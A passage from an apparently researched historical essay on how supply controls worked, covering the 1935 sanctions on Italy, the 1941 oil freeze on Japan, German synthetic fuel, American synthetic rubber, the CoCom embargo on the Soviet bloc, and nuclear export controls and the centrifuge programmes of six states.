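Crude was only a small part of Italy's oil imports, however, because the country had few refineries and bought mostly finished products. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (Ristuccia 2000), included fuel oil and refinery residues and reached a more favourable verdict, that the embargo could have succeeded if the United States had merely limited its exports of each product to peacetime levels. This seems the better estimate because it covers the fuels Italy used, but success would still have depended on American cooperation that nobody had secured.

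Coal gave the League less leverage, because Germany had left the League and kept selling. Over the eight months of sanctions, Italy would have needed about 11 million tons and could have obtained 8.6 million: 4.7 million from Germany, 2.9 million from railway stocks and 1 million from its own mines. Ristuccia thinks the regime could have covered most of the 2.4 million ton shortfall by cutting coal use in heating and construction, much as Olson would have predicted. Mussolini had already halted new construction in August 1935 to save materials.

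Strang estimates that the sanctions the League did impose would have taken about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency, but the League ended them in July 1936, after less than eight months. The British Admiralty believed that closing the Suez Canal to Italian ships would by itself have defeated Italy, but ministers ruled out such a blockade because it risked war.

### Japan: from licences to a freeze

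Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. Its own wells met less than a tenth of its needs. It revived an old programme to make liquid fuel from coal, which Financial History (2020) describes as unsuccessful.

The United States restricted exports to Japan in stages. The Export Control Act of July 1940 let the president require export licences, and Roosevelt used it within months to hold back aviation fuel and scrap metal. The United States kept selling ordinary grades of oil because officials feared that a complete ban would push Japan into seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Japan first tried to buy more oil from the Dutch. The talks failed, and on 11 June 1941 Japanese leaders decided to recall their negotiator, according to records held by JACAR, a Japanese digital archive.

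In late July Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of the Indies. Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, recounts that Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on 26 July against the advice of Admiral Stark, his chief of naval operations. Britain and the Dutch supported the freeze. An American exporter now needed a licence to ship oil to Japan and a second approval to release the frozen dollars that would pay for it, according to Friar Musings' *The Financial Freeze* (2026), a blog post that draws on Edward Miller's book *Bankrupting the Enemy*.

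A small committee dominated by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, decided which dollars to release. It released almost none, and oil shipments stopped. The administration had not formally declared an oil embargo in July (Friar Musings, *Unintended Consequences*, 2026), though both governments understood that one was in effect. Some reference works, such as EBSCO, say an embargo was announced on 1 August. According to EBSCO, Japan lost nearly 90% of its imported oil.

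Historians disagree about who decided to cut off oil to Japan in 1941. 안 (2024), *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지*, a Korean article on how the freeze on Japanese assets became an embargo, describes the two standard accounts. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley both think Roosevelt meant to keep selling Japan some oil. Anderson blames the cutoff on bureaucratic confusion, while Utley blames Acheson for acting on his own authority. If either is right, the United States imposed the harshest supply control of the period without Roosevelt having chosen it.

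Officials also did not expect Japan to respond as it did. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* reports that Acheson wanted what he called a "bullet-proof freeze" and argued that no rational Japanese leader could think an attack on the United States would end in anything but disaster. According to a 1941 memorandum in the U.S. State Department files, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by moving promptly against the Indies.

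Japanese leaders saw their oil stocks shrink every month. Admiral Nagano told the emperor that the navy had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted it could win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with Washington. In September, Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, warned in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941) that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July however tightly the government rationed civilians. The two estimates probably cover different stocks, since Nagano was speaking for the fleet.

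Suzuki then did a calculation much like the illustration of when controls start to have an effect. If Japan captured the southern territories in three or four months, it could have some of their oil after about six months and full use of it after two years. A navy with eighteen months of oil might just last until then. He said war was a risk and might not go to plan, but he was comparing it with the certainty of running out of supplies.

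Japan could also have accepted the limit, but that would have required withdrawing from China. On 14 October the prime minister, Prince Konoye, urged his war minister, General Tojo, to give way on this "for a time". Tojo refused, Konoye resigned, and Tojo replaced him. In its last proposal Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the Americans restored trade, supplied oil and stopped interfering in China. It wanted 4 million tons of oil a year from the United States, roughly its earlier average. American military planners favoured a temporary agreement to gain time for defending the Philippines, but Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped the idea after China and Britain objected.

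Morton describes a limited war plan in which Japan would seize the Dutch and British possessions, destroy the American fleet that threatened the sea route, fortify a ring of islands and negotiate from that position. Japan took the oilfields in early 1942, and in August 1943 its tankers were carrying about 1.75 million barrels a month to the home islands. By October 1944 American submarines had cut that to 300,000, according to Financial History, and by April 1945 almost nothing arrived. The embargo had lasted a little over four months when Japan attacked, and cutting off the oil again took a blockade and more than three years of war.

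### German petrol from coal

Germany used about 44 million barrels of oil in 1938 and imported roughly 70% of it. But it had plenty of coal, and German chemists knew two ways to turn coal into liquid fuel. In hydrogenation, engineers mix powdered coal with oil, heat it to about 450°C and force in hydrogen at several hundred atmospheres, which breaks coal's large molecules into smaller, liquid ones. The method used the high-pressure engineering of the Haber-Bosch process, and IG Farben, which had absorbed BASF, began producing petrol this way at Leuna in 1927. In the Fischer-Tropsch process, engineers first turn coal into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then combine these gases into liquid fuel over a catalyst.

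Both methods cost several times as much as buying petrol abroad. The industry grew because the government guaranteed IG Farben a price in December 1933 and then, in 1936, put fuel at the centre of its Four Year Plan for rearmament. Output reached about 3.3 million tons in 1940, 4.1 million in 1941 and 5.7 million in 1943. Advocates for ROTC, an American group that supports officer training, says synthetic fuel met 52% of German oil demand by 1943, which fits these figures.

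Outsiders had a fair idea of Germany's oil position. Time's wartime article *Hitler Missed the Tanker* put German synthetic output for 1941 at 30 million barrels, or about 4 million tons. It estimated that Axis-controlled Europe would produce 100 million barrels in all and need at least 115 million. It cited an estimate that Germany had 33 million barrels in reserve when the war began, and German forces captured another 20 million in France and the Low Countries. The 33 million barrels alone would have covered a shortfall of 15 million a year for a little over two years.

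Germany also tried to take oil by force. In summer 1942 its army advanced towards the Soviet oilfields in the Caucasus, but it never got useful quantities of oil from them. Synthetic fuel from hydrogenation plants kept the air force flying and made up nearly all of Germany's aviation petrol.

On 12 May 1944 American bombers began a sustained attack on Germany's synthetic oil plants. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*, which draws partly on records its staff collected close behind the front, the plants were making 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Synthetic aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany assigned up to 350,000 workers to repairs, but the bombers returned as soon as a plant restarted. They raided the Leuna plant 22 times, and its output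 from the first raid to the end of the war averaged 9% of capacity. Leuna also made synthetic nitrogen, so the raids cut explosives production as well. By the end of the year factories were adding rock salt to shell fillings because explosives were short.

The synthetic fuel industry made Germany less dependent on foreign sellers, but it concentrated production in about two dozen large plants. An embargo could not stop these plants, but they were vulnerable to bombing. Ball-bearing makers had dispersed their machines after the raids of 1943, while hydrogenation plants were too large to move into small workshops.

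### American synthetic rubber

In early 1942 Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, the source of more than 90% of America's natural rubber. The United States had used about 775,000 long tons of rubber in 1941 and held a stock of about 530,000, or eight months' supply. A government company had been buying rubber for this stockpile since June 1940, and in 1941 it ordered a few small synthetic rubber plants.

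A committee under the financier Bernard Baruch reported in September 1942 that military and other essential needs for rubber would exceed supply by 211,000 tons before January 1944 unless new plants filled the gap. To keep people from wearing out their tyres, the committee recommended rationing petrol across the country, even where it was plentiful. Consumption of natural rubber in 1942 was less than half that of 1941.

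The rubber companies pooled their research and settled on one recipe, called GR-S, which resembled a German rubber, Buna S. Chemists mixed two liquids, butadiene and styrene, as fine droplets in soapy water, where the molecules joined into long rubbery chains. The butadiene came from both petroleum and grain alcohol, which the United States had. The government paid for the plants and companies ran them.

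| Year | American synthetic rubber, all types (long tons, rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,000 |
| 1942 | 22,000 |
| 1943 | 232,000 |
| 1944 | 763,000 |
| 1945 | 820,000 |

By 1944 the American synthetic rubber industry was making almost as much rubber as the country had used in 1941. GR-S, the main synthetic rubber, overheated in heavy lorry tyres, so manufacturers saved natural rubber for those. Substitution took about two years, roughly twice as long as Germany had needed to replace imported nitrogen, and the United States relied on stocks and rationing in the meantime.

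### Mulder's argument and the replies

The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that the interwar threat of sanctions helped cause the aggression it was meant to prevent. The League's founders had watched the blockade of Germany and believed that the prospect of another would restrain states. Mulder thinks this worked on small countries, such as Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, which backed down from border wars. But Germany, Italy and Japan tried to make themselves able to withstand a blockade, first by producing more at home and then by conquering land that held what they could not produce. The sanctions on Italy were severe enough to alarm these governments but too weak to stop a war. In Mulder's account, as summarized in Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023), the League should have targeted Italy's commodities rather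 than its finances, and Italy won before its reserves ran out.

The German case fits his argument well. In August 1936, only weeks after the sanctions on Italy ended, Hitler wrote the memorandum that led to the Four Year Plan. It demanded self-sufficiency in fuel within eighteen months, at almost any cost.

Sceptics reply that these governments wanted conquest anyway. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, before anyone had imposed sanctions on a great power. Strang traces the invasion of Ethiopia to Mussolini's militarism and Social Darwinism, and Italy was shipping troops to East Africa from January 1935. When Germany guaranteed the price of Leuna's petrol in 1933, its shortage of foreign currency and the collapse of world trade would have been reason enough to make fuel at home. These dates don't rule out fear of blockade as a motive, however, because Mulder traces that fear to the blockade of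 1914 to 1919.

Ambition seems to explain what these states wanted better than fear of sanctions does, but fear explains more about their timing and methods. The Japanese army's 1936 programme already called for expansion into south-east Asia to secure raw materials, but gradually and by peaceful means if possible. The oil cut-off shortened the timetable to months. Mulder's thesis is less convincing for Italy after 1936. The regime campaigned hard for self-sufficiency, yet Italy's fuel imports rose. Mussolini had told parliament in 1934 that the country would have to go on importing liquid fuel.

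### Two risks for the controlling state

A state with strong industry and a suitable alternative raw material can replace the supplies it loses. The United States did this with rubber, and Germany did it, at great expense, with much of its petrol. The control then delays the target, which ends up with an industry it would not otherwise have built. Chemists had worked out the basic processes before the cut-off, so neither country had to wait for an invention.

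A state with no substitute ready may fight for the material it is denied if its forces can reach it. Japan had a powerful navy, and lightly defended oilfields lay to its south. Italy was just as dependent on imported oil, but its supply was never cut off, and it had no known oilfield within easy reach. The large deposits in Libya, which it already ruled, were not found until the 1950s.

A supply control is most likely to provoke an attack when the target expects it to work. A state that doesn't produce the material but has ample stocks can wait, but Japan's leaders expected their country to grow weaker every month and went to war while they still had enough oil to fight. A government that expects its control to work therefore has to prepare for an attack before the target's stocks run out, or offer terms that the target would prefer to war. In 1941 the United States had not finished reinforcing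 the Philippines, and Tojo would not accept its terms on China.

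## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

The Western embargo on the Soviet Union and its allies lasted more than four decades, while the oil embargo on Japan ended in war after little more than four months. The Soviet Union was a much harder target because it had its own oil, coal and metals and a huge heavy industry, so no outside supplier could make it run short of basic materials. But it lagged in electronics, computers and precision machine tools. NATO's armies were outnumbered, and according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the alliance chose in the early 1950s to compensate with better technology. That choice committed its members to keeping the technology from the Soviet bloc.

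### A gentlemen's agreement

Western governments ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in January 1950 and met in Paris. By 1953 it included the United States, Canada, Japan and most of NATO's European members. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, described its workings in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement. Decisions had to be unanimous but were not legally binding, and each government enforced them through its own laws. Members kept the proceedings secret, partly because some governments might have had to leave if their voters had found out.

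American aid gave the embargo its early strength. In 1949 the United States gave western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, while western Europe's trade with eastern Europe was worth $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that shipped forbidden goods. It never did, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members argued mainly about the industrial list because it covered dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines and computers. They banned some of these goods and allowed others in limited quantities. Members could sell the rest if they monitored who used them and reported the sale.

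During the Korean War the members set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, to run the restrictions on China and North Korea. China then faced a stricter embargo than the Soviet Union until 1957, when the members dropped the difference. It had made little practical sense, since the Soviet Union was China's ally and could buy the same goods and send them on.

A firm could also ask for a one-off exception, and CoCom nearly always agreed. It rejected 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States had objected to 30 of the 31 requests rejected in 1977. But American exporters also submitted nearly half of all requests, because computers dominated the exceptions and American firms led the world in making computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

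### Did the lists grow?

In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists expand, controlled goods leak and allies quarrel. The Office of Technology Assessment's estimates of the number of items on the embargo list only partly support the claim that lists expand.

| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
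| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

CoCom's embargo list more than tripled in length around the start of the Korean War and shrank by more than half after the war. According to a declassified CIA paper, the controls loosened gradually up to 1979 because the Soviet Union had learned to make some of the goods, countries outside CoCom had begun to sell others, and members wanted the trade. The first two changes meant that some of the bans no longer denied the Soviet Union anything.

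Counting items is a crude measure, since one entry can cover a whole class of machines. Lind and Mastanduno also take much of their evidence from Washington, where officials did want broader controls. A 1976 Defense Department report argued that the know-how to make a product mattered more than the product. The department then listed fifteen broad fields of technology, including software and computer networking. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American officials pressed their partners to restrict even ordinary personal computers. The lists grew in crises and shrank when tension eased, and the allies usually wanted shorter ones than Washington did.

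### The propeller machines

The best-known leak concerned machines for cutting submarine propellers. Submarines survive by not being heard, and a more precisely cut propeller makes less noise. In 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor, Soviet buyers began looking for Japanese machines that could cut such propellers. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB, then approached a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation.

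The first sale, which King's College London dates to April 1981, was of four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, and a computer controlled its movement along nine axes at once. CoCom banned the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for civilian use in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controllers and told its government that they were for the simpler machines. The equipment went to a shipyard in Leningrad, with a five-year service agreement. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines, which it disguised as drilling machines.

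Toshiba Machine had earlier refused the Soviet buyers. Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. A law firm later hired by the Toshiba Corporation concluded that the subsidiary's top managers had knowingly approved the sale. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* adds that the law firm's report described burned records and silenced whistle-blowers.

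Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and worked out why. When the affair became public in 1987, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and executives of the company and its parent resigned. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Members of Congress proposed banning all Toshiba imports, and one smashed a Toshiba radio in public.

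The Pentagon put the cost of undoing the damage at $1 billion or more, and other estimates went as high as $100 billion. It is doubtful that Toshiba and Kongsberg were largely responsible for the quieter submarines, as these estimates imply. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controllers over ten years. Some of those machines also made submarine propellers. Soviet military intelligence had separately obtained a Western acoustic analyser for quietening submarines. The Toshiba machines may have been better than the others, but Soviet shipyards already had Western equipment for making propellers. The Norwegian findings are stronger evidence of leakage than the Toshiba sale alone, because they show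 firms in several member countries breaking the rules for years.

### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982, Western governments argued over a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas west. Western European firms had contracts to help the Soviet Union build it. The Soviet Union wanted Western equipment, the Europeans wanted the gas and the orders, and CoCom's rules did not forbid the project.

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law to crush the Solidarity trade union movement. President Reagan responded with sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, including a ban on American equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that built turbines under American licences. Such firms in Britain and France would break American law if they fulfilled contracts they had already signed, even with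 goods made in their own factories.

European governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister called the ban economic warfare against America's allies. European governments told their firms to ignore it and fulfil their contracts, and Reagan lifted it in November. Lind and Mastanduno cite a verdict that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

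The United States had a legal hold over the European firms, which depended on American designs and business. But an extraterritorial rule works only if foreign firms obey it, and their governments told them not to. The allies had accepted CoCom to deny the Soviet Union military technology, not to punish Moscow for events in Poland, least of all at the expense of their own workers. Some of the same resentment returned decades later, when Washington pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales by its chip-tool makers.

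### Delay and the problem of absorption

Estimates of how far CoCom held the Soviet Union back vary widely. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading 1981 study of Soviet imports of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint because it helped delay Soviet military progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The CIA reported in 1982 that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons.

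According to the CIA's report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), Soviet buyers had acquired hundreds of pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, partly through dummy companies. The CIA judged that this equipment, if combined, could meet all the Soviet military's need for high-quality microelectronics. The Defense Department later calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, which is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate of no more than five years in 1978. Apart from Hanson's, these judgements came from officials who ran the controls or wanted them tightened, so they are better evidence that a lead existed than of how much of it CoCom produced.

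Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the Western technology it needed but fell behind because it could not absorb it. Absorbing a technology means learning to use it, spreading it through the economy and improving on it. Under any supply control, a smuggled machine adds to the target's supply only if someone there can run it, and substitution is complete only when local factories can do without the foreign supplier.

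Central planning made it difficult for Soviet industry to absorb Western technology. Managers had to meet production quotas, and trying out a new process put the quota at risk. Suppliers in different industries had few direct links with each other. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, Western firms had moved on to better ones. In one case that Hanson studied, managers at a chemical plant asked British exporters to rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. An embargo cannot explain why the chemical industry stayed dependent on Western firms, because those firms were supplying its equipment and helping to operate it.

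The argument is weaker for weapons. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the Soviet Union was far better at assimilating Western equipment than American officials had believed. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved their radar designers about five years. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they kept its part number. More than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western hardware or documents. Weapons programmes had priority over the civilian economy for funds and talented people.

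The same Defense Department paper predicted that the gap would widen again as chips became more complex, because engineers would need better equipment and much more time to copy each one. The Soviet Union kept needing newer chips, so a Soviet factory could master one generation and still be behind. The Los Angeles Times report *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* described a Pentagon study that found the United States well ahead in microelectronics and high-speed data processing, while the Soviet Union matched or led the West in tanks and artillery.

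The case for CoCom is that it further slowed the Soviet Union's already slow acquisition of Western technology. Each year Soviet weapons designers submitted more than 3,500 requests for particular Western items, and their collectors met about a third. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as a sign that controls and counterintelligence had some effect. The Soviet authorities set aside about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases, or 2.5 billion over five years, and recorded savings in research costs of about 1.4 billion for 1976–80. The savings figure covers only part of what they collected and leaves out the value of the time they gained, so the programme may still have been worthwhile. But the Soviet Union had to use money and skilled people to obtain things that a Western firm could simply order.

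The embargo probably also made it harder for the Soviet bloc to absorb Western technology. A smuggler often gets only the machine, without the training, spare parts and later models that a lawful buyer receives. Lind and Mastanduno weigh the controls and the planned economy as separate explanations, but the two probably reinforced each other. Their main argument is still strong, because the chemical industry had Western help and remained dependent.

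The controls delayed some military projects but did not impose a limit. Guided missiles, for example, need very precise ball bearings. According to the CIA's account, Soviet factories could probably have made good enough bearings on their own machines by throwing away many failures. In the 1970s the Nixon administration allowed an American company to sell them precision grinders, which let them mass-produce the bearings sooner. Only a few such machines would have met the missile designers' needs, so one sale could defeat the ban, and firms in other countries sold similar machines.

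The exporting countries paid for the controls too. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), a National Academy of Sciences study estimated that American controls cost the United States 188,000 jobs and $9 billion of output a year without significantly improving its security. The study counted only American losses. Delaying Soviet weapons by a few years could have been worth more than $9 billion a year to NATO, but nobody had a reliable way to estimate the value of a delay.

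### Wassenaar

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia and several other former members of the Soviet bloc. Members keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods and exchange information about exports. The arrangement is not directed at any named country, and each government decides for itself whether to sell, whereas one member's objection could block a sale under CoCom. Members can still obstruct changes to the lists, and Russia has held up attempts to update them.

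China is neither a member of Wassenaar nor one of its agreed targets, so the United States has built its controls on China outside it. Lind and Mastanduno expect these controls to work less well than CoCom did. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They also think Chinese firms, which compete in world markets, are much better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet factories were.

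## Nuclear suppliers and states that built their own plants, 1974 to 2026

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used American heavy water. CoCom had restricted nuclear exports for more than twenty years, but only to communist countries, and the main suppliers now had to agree on what to withhold from everyone else. They were trying to keep most states from having any nuclear weapons, a limit that is harder to enforce than a cap on tanks or aircraft because a state needs very little material to build its first weapon.

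### Fissile material and uranium ore

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Producing these fissile materials is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. A state can enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, or it can irradiate uranium in a reactor and reprocess the spent fuel to separate the plutonium. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016), Acton calls enrichment and reprocessing the most sensitive nuclear technologies. He counted only fifteen states that did either, nine of which did both.

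Every nuclear programme starts with uranium ore, but the ore is hard to control because deposits are common and a weapons programme needs little of it. A large power reactor uses nearly 200 tons of natural uranium a year, while a first bomb takes a few tons. A deposit too poor to interest a mining company can therefore supply a small arsenal. According to Acton, inspectors did not monitor uranium mines at all until Iran agreed to it in 2015.

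### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III.2, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), members may not supply other states with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make it, unless international inspectors monitor the material. Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen states, meeting as the Zangger Committee, worked out which goods the rule covered.

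India had not joined the treaty. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London to agree on stricter terms, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), which grew out of these meetings. The Soviet Union took part as a supplier, although it was CoCom's main target. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978 and then did almost nothing until 1991. It now has 48 member governments.

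The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first list, the trigger list, covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, special materials and the know-how that goes with them. Selling any of these triggers a requirement for inspections in the buyer's country. The members added a second list, for dual-use goods, in 1992 after discovering that Iraq, an NPT member, had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to make listed ones. Since 2004 the guidelines have also called for government controls on unlisted goods that may be meant for a weapons programme.

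The buyer's government must promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, to protect them against theft and to pass them on only on the same terms (VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025)). Since 1992, a buyer without nuclear weapons must also accept inspections of all its nuclear activities, not just of the item it buys.

As in the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member decides on its own licences, and the guidelines are not legally binding. But a member that refuses to sell a dual-use item notifies the others, who are supposed to consult that member before approving the same sale. This makes it harder for a buyer to get the item from another member after being refused. A member determined to sell can still do so, and Acton says China broke the rules by agreeing to supply Pakistan with reactors.

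### What inspectors add

A licensing official sees only the goods that cross a border. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, track nuclear material afterwards. They check that the uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant equals the amount leaving in the product and the waste, since a discrepancy may mean that someone has diverted some. Inspectors can raise the alarm about a diversion but cannot physically stop it.

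Inspections and export controls each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Suppliers can sell reactors and fuel more freely if inspectors will notice misuse. Export controls force a government that wants a secret plant to buy the parts through smugglers, whose orders may reveal the plant.

Both systems failed in Iraq. While inspectors checked the sites Iraq had declared, Iraq built a secret weapons programme elsewhere, partly with centrifuge components from Western companies. The IAEA had the legal right to look for undeclared sites but few means of doing so. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at short notice and requires states to report trade in certain equipment. By 2014, it was in force in 118 of the 184 NPT members without nuclear weapons. Acton thinks finding small centrifuge plants is almost certainly still the agency's biggest technical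 problem.

Governments have also struggled to act on what inspectors find. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1994 and Iran in 2005, before either had a weapon. North Korea tested one in 2006.

### Six programmes

Four of the six programmes in the table below drew on the same leaked centrifuge technology. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked at a Dutch laboratory and left with plans for Europe's most advanced centrifuge, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. Khan built Pakistan's enrichment programme and later ran a network that sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

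Nobody has measured how many years the controls cost each state, so the fifth column gives rough judgements based on the dates.

| | Could supply at home | Suppliers refused | What got through | Years that controls added | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | neither ore nor industry | nearly all sensitive plant | uranium and centrifuges, the latter from Khan's network | unclear, since the programme was failing anyway | gave it up in 2003 |
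| Iraq | some ore, some industry | little before 1990, nearly everything after | centrifuge parts from Western firms | few before 1990 | war and inspectors, from 1991 |
| Pakistan | some ore, little industry | French reprocessing plant, American aid | Dutch designs, Western equipment, Chinese help | few for uranium, up to twenty for plutonium | tested weapons in 1998 |
| North Korea | ore and heavy industry | almost everything after 2006 | centrifuge technology from Pakistan | few | tested a weapon in 2006 |
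| Iran | some ore, growing industry | Russian centrifuge plant, Chinese conversion plant | designs and parts from Khan's network | probably several | no known weapon; bombed in 2025 and 2026 |
| South Africa | ore and industry | American reactor fuel | earlier Western training and equipment | none that mattered | built six bombs, then dismantled them |

Libya worked on its programme for some thirty years and spent a good deal of oil money on it without producing a weapon. It had the machines, or at least many of their parts, but too few people who could make them work. Soviet chemical plants with Western equipment had a similar problem. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced the programme that December. Libya's disclosures damaged Khan's network more than years of licensing had. The Arms Control Association reports that the disclosures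 forced Pakistan to open its own two-month investigation.

Pakistan shows that a state with the designs and the will needs little else to enrich uranium. Khan founded his laboratory in July 1976 and first enriched uranium in April 1978, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He bought equipment from hundreds of companies in at least twenty countries. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Could anything be done to stop them?* adds that China eventually gave generous help. Suppliers were more successful at restricting Pakistan's plutonium production. In 1978, under American pressure, France withdrew from a contract to build a reprocessing plant, and Pakistan had no reactor of its own for making weapons plutonium until the late 1990s.

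Iran began with similar centrifuge designs about ten years after Pakistan but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006, nearly twenty years after it received its first foreign blueprints. The United States had persuaded Russia in 1995 to drop the sale of a centrifuge plant, and China in 1997 to drop the sale of a plant for converting uranium into the form that centrifuges use. Iran eventually built both kinds of plant itself. The contrast with Pakistan suggests that tighter controls delayed Iran by years. But Iran was also at war with Iraq until 1988, had no one like Khan at home and may have felt less urgency than Pakistan did after India's test.

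North Korea made its first plutonium in a reactor it had built itself and fueled with its own uranium. Supply controls did not delay the program, but a 1994 deal did. North Korea froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the freeze lasted about eight years.

South Africa was the strongest producer of the six states, with large uranium mines and its own enrichment process. The United States stopped sending fuel for South Africa's research reactor in the mid-1970s, and by the early 1980s South Africa was making its own. Its government ended the weapons programme around 1990, as the war in neighbouring Angola wound down and apartheid approached its end, and joined the NPT in 1991. Outside pressure may have affected the decision to end the programme, but a shortage of nuclear goods did not.

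Industry alone does not explain these outcomes. Pakistan had little more industry than Libya, and Iraq probably had more than Pakistan. Above all, Libya lacked an organisation that could run a large technical project.

### Kemp: the basic centrifuge is within reach

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the State Department, argued more generally in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that suppliers can control. That design has stayed the same while ordinary factories and engineers have improved almost everywhere. A small plant is also very hard to detect. He therefore thought governments should rely less on withholding technology and more on changing the motives that make states want the bomb.

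Kemp's evidence is a history of centrifuge programmes, backed by interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. MIT News' *3 Questions* gives 21 programmes, while Kemp's abstract refers to twenty countries. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states built enrichment plants without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with a minimum of people and equipment. Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

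American officials had worried about this much earlier. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that in the 1950s the occupation authorities in West Germany refused to let a German firm sell centrifuges to Brazil. A contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission later concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small secret plant, though it would need foreign help to build one quickly (National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*).

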